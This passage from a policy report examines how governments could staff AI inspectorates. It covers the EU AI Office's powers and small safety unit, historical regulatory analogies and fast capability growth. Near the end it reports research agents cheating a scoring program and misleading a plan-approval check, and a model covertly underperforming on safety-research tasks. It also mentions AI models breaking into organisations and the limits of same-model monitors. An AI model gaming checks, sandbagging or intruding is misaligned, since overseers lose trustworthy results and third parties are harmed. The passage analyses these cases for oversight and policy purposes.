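The June draft of the Great American AI Act would also have moved the centre out of NIST. Obernolte's bill and the FRONTIER Act will both lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes them first.

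### The European Union: powers with few staff

#### What the Commission can order

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act against developers of general-purpose models, acting through the AI Office. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes the office's powers as a series of steps.

The Commission can begin by asking a developer for documents or any other information it needs to check that the company is obeying the law. The European Commission's *Article 91* requires the request to state its purpose, the deadline and the fines for a false or incomplete answer. If the information is not enough, or if the office's panel of independent scientists warns of a serious risk, the Commission can evaluate the model itself or appoint outside experts to do it.

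To evaluate an AI model, the European Commission can require access through a remote connection and even to source code. Detailed rules published on EUR-Lex, the EU's database of laws, let it specify the tools, the time limit and how quickly the model must respond. Without such requirements, a developer could comply with an order by providing a connection too slow for a long test.

If the Commission finds a breach or a serious risk, it can require the developer to reduce the risk, restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market. If the developer offers to fix a problem during discussions with the Commission, the Commission can make that promise legally binding.

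Fines can reach 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, 3 percent would be more than €9 billion. Christoph gives a lower maximum of 1 percent for companies that ignore a request or refuse access to a model, but the text of the law, reproduced on ai-act-law.eu as *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, applies the 3 percent maximum to those failures too. The Commission imposes these fines directly, so it doesn't have to wait for 27 national regulators.

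These powers still leave gaps. Developers do not need the Commission's approval to release a model. They must tell the AI Office when they expect a model in training to become large enough to count as a systemic risk, but the Act generally exempts testing before release. As a result, the July break-in at Hugging Face fell into a legal grey area, according to a New York Times investigation summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). The summer's worst incidents happened inside the companies, where the AI Office has weaker powers than it does over models already on sale.

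Applying the rules also takes a lot of judgement. A voluntary code of practice, which most leading developers have signed, explains how to comply with the Act. It lets each company choose the tests and safeguards it considers "appropriate" and justify the choice. As with performance-based rules for nuclear plants, an official who wants to reject a company's explanation has to know what a better test would be.

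#### Counting the staff

Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counted 36 people in the unit that oversees the most capable models. Other counts from that summer differ slightly:

- In June, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told the European Parliament that the AI Office had more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in the safety unit, as reported by Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*.
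- On 1 August tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*, drawing on Politico, gave 37.
- Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis* cites a researcher's estimate of about 35, out of 145 in the whole office.

The differences could come from departures, vacancies or whether the count includes support staff. The Associated Press wrote on 31 July that the EU was expanding the office with "an additional 38 people". These were probably the unit's existing staff, because the office as a whole had barely grown since June.

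Whichever count is right, the European unit is small for its task. METR employs 30 people and concentrates on the risks from models acting as agents. The European unit has to cover those risks as well as chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and mass manipulation, and also has to enforce the law.

The independent experts who led the drafting of the code of practice wanted 100 people in the safety unit and 200 enforcing the Act as a whole. Pour Demain, a think tank cited by Christoph, recommends at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. These numbers are informed guesses, since no government had enforced rules like these before, but even the lowest would nearly triple the size of the safety unit.

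To grow from 36 to 160 people in four years, the unit would need a net gain of 31 a year. It might have to hire more than twice that many to allow for departures and training. The entire AI Office grew from just over 125 people in September 2025 to just over 140 nine months later.

#### Why hiring is slow

The Commission pays its staff on fixed scales. Transformer reported in September 2025 that recent advertisements for AI Office jobs offered about $55,000 to $120,000. EU staff pay very little tax, so comparing salaries before tax exaggerates the gap with Britain. But the top of the AI Office's range for senior technical jobs is still below the bottom of AISI's.

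Candidates also have to wait several months for a decision, and some take other jobs in the meantime. They must be EU citizens and willing to live in Brussels, but many of Europe's best AI researchers have moved to the United States, London or Paris. András Baneth, a consultant on EU staffing, said there was also a political wish to balance the 27 nationalities, though he doubted that any written rule required it. Each condition makes sense for an ordinary civil service, but together they exclude most of the candidates in a speciality that has so few people.

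Senior posts took even longer to fill. The safety unit had no permanent head from the middle of 2024 until the end of 2025. In January 2026 the Commission appointed Matthieu Delescluse, an experienced official with a doctorate in neuroscience but no direct background in AI safety, according to tportal. Applications for the post of lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024. The Commission announced at the end of July 2026 that it had appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*. By then a panel of 60 independent experts had held its first meeting. The office can use such outside experts for evaluations, but few independent people anywhere are qualified to assess a frontier model.

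The office's funding and computing power are also uncertain. It has €46.5 million, while Britain's taskforce started with £100 million, and that money must also pay for units that encourage research and socially useful applications of AI. Gardhouse and colleagues could not establish how the office would get the computing power for its own evaluations. They say renting it from commercial cloud companies could be a security risk when the tests involve dangerous abilities.

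#### The first information requests

Before August the office had to rely on persuasion. In March 2026 one of its officials said larger developers had been slow to share information, including a summary of their training data that the Act already required (Bertuzzi, 2026, *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance*).

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its powers took effect. That date comes from *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers in the EU. Mondaq gives 29 August, which must be too late because Virkkunen discussed the requests in an interview published on the 26th.

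In that interview, Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, she described two sets of questions. One went to some developers of the most advanced models and covered how they prevented people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they gave outside evaluators, what they did with outsiders' safety advice and how they monitored models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies and covered copyright and training data. The Commission has not said how many companies received the safety questions, though some news reports gave the impression that all 30 did.

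The Commission also has not named the companies that received requests. Virkkunen said that some developers had received none because the Commission was already in close discussions with them. A spokesman said on 1 September that the Commission was in "close contact" with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises*. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether these two companies, whose models had broken into other organisations that summer, had to answer formal questions or only took part in conversations. The difference matters because a company can be fined for giving a false answer to a formal request.

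A request like this comes before any formal investigation. If a company does not reply, the Commission can send a second request and then impose a fine. It can also evaluate the model or order changes. Mätzler, writing in December, sees the requests as the end of a period when the office mostly cooperated with developers.

Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, was less impressed. He said in the autumn that enforcement was "not on the level" he wanted and that the Commission worked too slowly for such a fast-moving technology, Uuk reports. The Commission's leaders had not yet decided whether to tighten regulation, since Europe alone could suffer economically and politically if other governments did not follow. Michael McNamara, another member of the Parliament, warned that the Trump administration might treat enforcement as an attack on American business. That risk may make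 the Commission hesitate to use its strongest powers even when its specialists are sure of their findings.

### Whether the three could help one another

In principle, these bodies could make up for much of what the others lack. AISI could test a model, the AI Office could act on the result, and the US centre could contribute its specialists and its closeness to the main developers. AISI and the US centre have already agreed to share research and work together on testing. The EU, Britain and the United States also belong to an international network that is developing common test methods.

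The testing bodies can share methods more easily than findings. Companies give AISI access to their models partly because it cannot punish them. If AISI passed a damaging result to the European Union and the EU fined the developer, other developers might offer less access or none. To share findings without losing access, AISI would need either the developer's permission or a British law that guaranteed its access. The White House might also object, since it reportedly wanted American officials to see new models before British testers did.

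The AI Office could avoid the problem by ordering access itself and using AISI's published tests. It would still need people who could run those tests and defend the results against the developer's experts, and the governments are partly competing with each other for such people. Friederike Grosse-Holz, one of the safety unit's early recruits, came from AISI, and at least two of the AI Office's staff moved to AISI in 2025.

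## How far the historical sequence fits AI

In the nuclear sequence, a government puts a law and a competent regulator in place before anyone bids to build a reactor. This order depends on the government being able to decide when the technology arrives, which no government can now do for AI.

### Comparing AI with reactors and steamboats

A country buying its first reactor usually imports a design that another country has already licensed, and can borrow foreign rules that suit it. A government that wants to oversee frontier models can similarly copy the European Union's AI Act or reuse the testing methods that Britain's AISI has published. But no foreign regulator has licensed the models, and the tests may soon be too easy to be useful.

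A country new to nuclear power can also wait, as the United Arab Emirates did when it kept a finished reactor at Barakah idle until the operators were ready. AI is already in wide use, so any inspectors a government trains will start work years after the public began using it. But the nuclear sequence of training people before using the technology still fits fairly well where the state is the customer. A health ministry, for example, can refuse to let an AI agent handle prescriptions until someone competent has tested it.

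Private companies build the most advanced AI models, but private ownership did not stop Congress from putting better inspectors aboard steamboats in 1852. An AI company is harder to see inside than a boiler, though. METR recently sent four researchers to Anthropic for 11 weeks to study how much AI was speeding up the company's own research, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). The researchers could publish their main conclusions about risk, but METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic had a legitimate concern about confidential information helping its competitors, but the redactions leave outsiders unable to check the conclusions. Mother Jones points out that METR's access depends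 on company policy and that METR has far less independence than bank examiners do.

Models also change after release. A nuclear plant's design stays much the same for decades, but a later version of Claude Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack that the original had failed to complete. A new jailbreak can make even an unchanged model more dangerous. AI therefore needs repeated inspection, as steamboats did, more than it needs one thorough approval.

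The last difference is that a reactor can't be hidden or copied, whereas anyone who has a model's files can copy them and run the model without a conspicuous site. Training a new frontier model is much easier to detect because it takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips. Inspectors could therefore watch large training runs somewhat as they watch reactors, but they would have little hope of finding every copy of a stolen or openly published model.

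AI is closer to steamboats in its timing, since regulators are trying to catch up with an industry that is already operating. Frequent explosions showed Congress that the old steamboat law was failing, but a government worried about a single AI catastrophe has to learn from tests and smaller incidents instead, such as the break-ins of summer 2026.

### What happens during 18 months of training

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's November update, found that AI models' time horizon, here the length of task they complete half the time, was doubling about every 3.6 months on largely software tasks. If a quantity doubles every d months, then after T months it has grown by a factor of

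2<sup>T/d</sup>

If AI models' time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it would double five times, or grow 32-fold, during an 18-month course for inspectors. In November, the best public models could do tasks that take a person up to 27 hours. A class that started then would graduate when models could do tasks of about 860 hours, or five months of full-time work.

The result is very sensitive to the doubling time. METR originally estimated this at about seven months for 2019 to 2025, according to its January update (METR, 2026).

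| Length of training | Growth if the horizon doubles every 3.6 months | Every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 20 weeks, as for the first chemical weapons inspectors | 2.4 times | 1.6 times |
| 12 months | 10 times | 3.3 times |
| 18 months | 32 times | 6 times |
| 24 months, the limit for American reactor inspectors | 100 times | 11 times |

A task that takes 32 times as long is not necessarily 32 times harder. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking a person 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks taking two minutes. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rose fairly steadily with each doubling of length. Models have already passed the 30-minute mark, so this finding changes how past progress should be read more than it changes the forecast. There are also few measurements of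 very long tasks. As of January, METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the times for the rest.

The more serious objection is that real work is messier than a test. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that extrapolating from METR's chart greatly overstates what AI can do inside AI companies. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* supports this, reporting that in October OpenAI's agents completed only 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, far shorter than METR's 27 hours.

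But the same figures show rapid growth. In October the agents completed 35 percent of tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range, up from 23 percent in March on tasks half as long. At that modest level of reliability, the length of task they could handle had more than doubled in seven months. Researchers may have become better at choosing suitable tasks, and Naam finds much slower growth at 80 percent reliability. Still, if the length doubled every seven months, it would increase six-fold during an 18-month course, enough to make much of the original teaching material out of date.

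For hacking, the faster figure may be the better guide, because a break-in, much like a test task, either works or fails. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no planted route for the attacker, and expected it to defeat every model released in 2026. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the model, without the safeguards in its public version, broke in on all 12 attempts. The median run cost $168. At METR's rate, the time horizon would have grown about 2.6-fold while AISI was building the test.

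Longer tests also cost more. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates the cost of comparing AI with people on 50 new tasks of 32 hours each. Having two people attempt each task would take 3,200 hours in total and could easily cost over $1 million. If the tasks had to be 32 times longer, the same comparison would cost at least $32 million, more than three times the US centre's yearly budget. Each attempt would take a person about six months, by which time the models would have improved again.

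### Which skills would last

Some parts of an inspector's knowledge go out of date more slowly than others. Someone who understands measurement will know how little ten runs can prove, whatever the model. Security staff were separating networks, limiting permissions and watching for dishonest insiders long before AI agents existed. Investigation may change least. After an incident, an investigator still has to secure the records before anyone edits them, interview people separately and compare their accounts with the logs.

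Knowledge of particular models goes out of date much faster. A trainee might spend weeks learning how to bypass one generation's safeguards, where its agents tend to fail and which tests still challenge it, and need none of this a year later. Even some general methods, such as reading a model's written reasoning, depend on choices that companies may reverse. Engadget reports that after the Zero Energy results, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advised organisations to treat any analysis of cyber risk from 2025 or earlier as outdated.

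The lasting skills could therefore make up most of a first course, followed by short, frequent updates on current models. This would also widen the pool of recruits. A government could hire statisticians, accident investigators and bank examiners, few of whom have offers from AI companies, and teach them about AI, much as the chemical weapons inspectorate hired people from chemical plants. It would still need a smaller group who worked with the newest models every week, because an investigator who doesn't know that an agent can do something may not think to check whether it did.

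### Whether AI can supply the missing inspectors

AI progress makes inspectors' knowledge out of date, but it might also produce AI systems that can do some of the inspectors' work. An experiment at Anthropic shows how much these systems can already do when someone defines success for them. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, set teams of AI agents to reduce ten faults in small open models, including deception, flattery and made-up claims. Five agents worked on each fault at once. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour, received a score from a separate program, and then kept trying for up to 48 hours.

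The best methods reduced all ten faults, usually without much loss of general ability, and also worked on a test the agents had never seen. The researchers compared them with ideas from 28 people experienced in AI safety, who had up to eight hours each and covered seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. An agent cost about $4 an hour, against $150 for a person.

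The contest favoured the agents because they could revise their methods after seeing the scores, while the people had only one attempt. The agents' result was also the best of about 150 scored methods, so some of its lead was luck. The researchers present the experiment as evidence for a division of labour in which people choose the tests and AI searches for ways to pass them.

Choosing tests is a large part of an inspectorate's work, and AI is much weaker at this kind of judgement. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models which of two AI safety research proposals was better. Experienced researchers had rated the proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The test used only 92 pairs of proposals, in which one had scored clearly higher and the raters were confident. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the raters 60 percent of the time, compared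 with an estimated 77 percent for other researchers. With so few pairs, the margin of error is about 10 points either way, so the model may have done little better than chance. By the same estimate, even experts disagreed with the raters on nearly a quarter of these easiest cases, so the standard itself is uncertain.

Other evidence supports the same conclusion. In METR's November tests, AI models designed evaluations, and METR staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 AI-written research proposals with the work of human researchers in four fields. In a blind expert review of a sample, the AI proposals came closest to the human papers in presentation and fell furthest behind in their chances of success. A regulator without enough experts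 would struggle to notice that difference.

For now, an inspectorate can use AI to repeat tests, search logs and try thousands of attacks on a safeguard, while people decide what to look for and whether the evidence is good enough. If AI could do the work that takes up half of the staff's hours, and checking it took a tenth of their current total hours, the same work would need 60 percent of the hours. The 36 people in the EU's safety unit could then do what now takes 60 people. That would help a great deal, but it would not give them expertise in a field where they had none.

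#### Using a developer's model to check the developer

The best AI tool a government can get for inspecting an AI company may be made by that same company. The company could decide which version officials get and how well it works on their tasks. It might also see the officials' questions and learn from them what they suspect.

The problem would remain even if the company were honest. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper by four researchers at AISI, argues that AI-run safety research could produce a convincing but wrong assessment even if no model is trying to deceive anyone. Developers train models partly to win human approval, so the mistakes that remain tend to be ones that human reviewers miss. Copies of a model, or models with similar training, are also likely to make the same mistakes.

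Suppose two reviewers each miss 10 percent of serious faults. If their mistakes are independent, the pair misses only 1 percent. But if the second misses 70 percent of the faults that got past the first, the pair misses 7 percent (0.10 × 0.70). Adding more copies of the same reviewer would help very little, although the extra favourable reports might look reassuring.

Anthropic's experiment had this weakness because the monitor checking for cheating was the same model, Claude Opus 4.8, as the agents it watched. It found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Most cases involved resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score, but in eight the agent tried to mislead the program that approved its plans. Nobody knows how many more cases a monitor with different blind spots would have found. OpenAI found a different problem in GPT-6 Astra, which did worse on coding tasks presented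 as safety research than on matched tasks presented as capabilities work, according to Zvi's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*. An OpenAI researcher thought the model might have found the tasks suspicious, but a regulator relying on it would get worse work whatever the reason.

Officials can reduce these risks by using models from several companies, including open ones that they run on their own computers. They can also plant known faults and count how many the AI finds. If they plant 30 and the AI finds them all, they can be about 95 percent confident that it misses fewer than one in ten faults of that kind. This test covers only faults that officials know how to plant, so people still have to examine some cases from the beginning.

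### Which should come first

Governments that have neither enough specialists nor settled rules disagree about where to start. Each of the four main answers has some support in the historical record.

#### Build capacity before writing rules

Officials who have tested a technology know which requirements an inspector can check. The 1838 steamboat act, which specified no test, did little detectable good. AI law can fail in the same way, and it can also become outdated. Caputo notes that the EU's AI Act regulates "models", although agents and systems built from several parts may become a greater source of risk. He also expects the Act's threshold for computing power to matter more than its drafters intended, because an office with few staff needs a simple way to decide which models to examine. A government with experienced testers could rely less on such thresholds. Britain has come closest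 to this approach, and AISI's staff would be well placed to advise on a law.

A testing body without legal duties has little protection. In 2026 American officials stopped the US centre from publishing, and AISI nearly lost access to the newest models, all without a change in the law. "Enough" capacity is also hard to define while models improve this quickly, so a government that waits until its experts feel ready may never write the rules.

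#### Write rules first

A law can create demand for specialists. Finance ministries are more willing to pay for posts that a statute requires, and good engineers may prefer jobs where companies must answer their questions. The law can also require developers to pay fees that cover salaries. The nuclear sequence follows this logic, since Parliament passes the law before the regulator hires most of its staff. The EU's AI Office can now formally question developers, and its staff will learn from the answers.

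But legal duties have not been enough to staff the AI Office's safety unit. Other countries may have a similar gap between institutions and technical skills. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report by the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, examined public information on 24 countries. Most had relatively well-prepared institutions but were weaker in technical evaluation and verification. Fewer than 30 percent had stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses. The report covers a single point in time, so the skills may still follow, but setting up institutions evidently doesn't produce them quickly.

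Bad rules can also last. Congress took 14 years to replace the steamboat act of 1838. A government can reduce this risk by starting with a narrow law that guarantees access to models, requires companies to report incidents and protects employees who speak up. Officials need little technical knowledge to write such a law, and their specialists can set tests and limits later through regulations.

#### Slow development until capacity exists

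If overseers cannot learn as fast as developers build, governments could slow the developers. Lengthening the doubling time from 3.6 to 7.2 months would cut the growth during an 18-month course from 32-fold to less than six-fold. The commentator Zvi reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member who previously led AI safety at the US centre, wants a pause until alignment (making models behave as intended) and security are much better.

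*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out the most detailed plan for halting work towards superintelligence. The paper is by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which considers AI far beyond human ability a threat to human survival. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> arithmetic operations, a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk, and would have to approve and monitor any above 10<sup>22</sup>. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. The coalition would also restrict research that could lead to superintelligence, since better methods can make up for fewer chips. People could keep using existing AI. The halt might last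 decades, because it is meant to last until alignment is solved, which would take much longer than training inspectors.

The plan's main difficulty is that it is meant to give governments time to train inspectors, but enforcing it would require many of those inspectors already. They would need to find chips, enter data centres and determine what the machines were being used for. Some of this work resembles arms control more than model testing, so governments might train people for it fairly quickly, but judging whether a piece of research was forbidden would take considerable expertise. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will does not exist and that their plan would give up useful technology. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Six months is long enough for a 20-week course but not for the two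 years of training that a reactor inspector may need.

In a milder version, developers would agree to limit the pace. OpenAI has proposed comparing companies by their models' prediction error during pretraining and has published its own figures. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi welcomes the idea but notes that the measure ignores later training and that scores depend on the text and method each company uses. Outside specialists would have to make the scores comparable before anyone could enforce a limit.

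#### Keep the state small and flexible

Some people draw the opposite conclusion from the speed of AI. If much of an inspector's knowledge soon goes out of date, a large permanent staff could spend years enforcing tests that no longer measure anything useful. A small group of experts could instead set goals, hire outside help, use private assessors and change its methods often. Caputo favours narrow regulation, more transparency and closer tracking of the inputs to AI development, including data, new algorithms and the computing power models use while answering. But he also wants regulators to have greater capacity, so his proposal only partly supports this view.

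Such a group could use forecasts to decide when to act. For example, it could require new tests whenever models' time horizon doubled, because at METR's latest rate the horizon could grow ten-fold between yearly tests. It could also start building a harder test before models had passed the current one.

But the forecasts are not good enough to replace much staff. Even AISI misjudged how long Zero Energy would last. Over 18 months, METR's old and new doubling times give predictions that differ more than fivefold. Naam thinks both tests and forecasts are drifting further from real work. Someone in government has to decide which forecast to believe and whether a private assessor's new method is sound. A small staff also has few people to send to an incident that nobody predicted.
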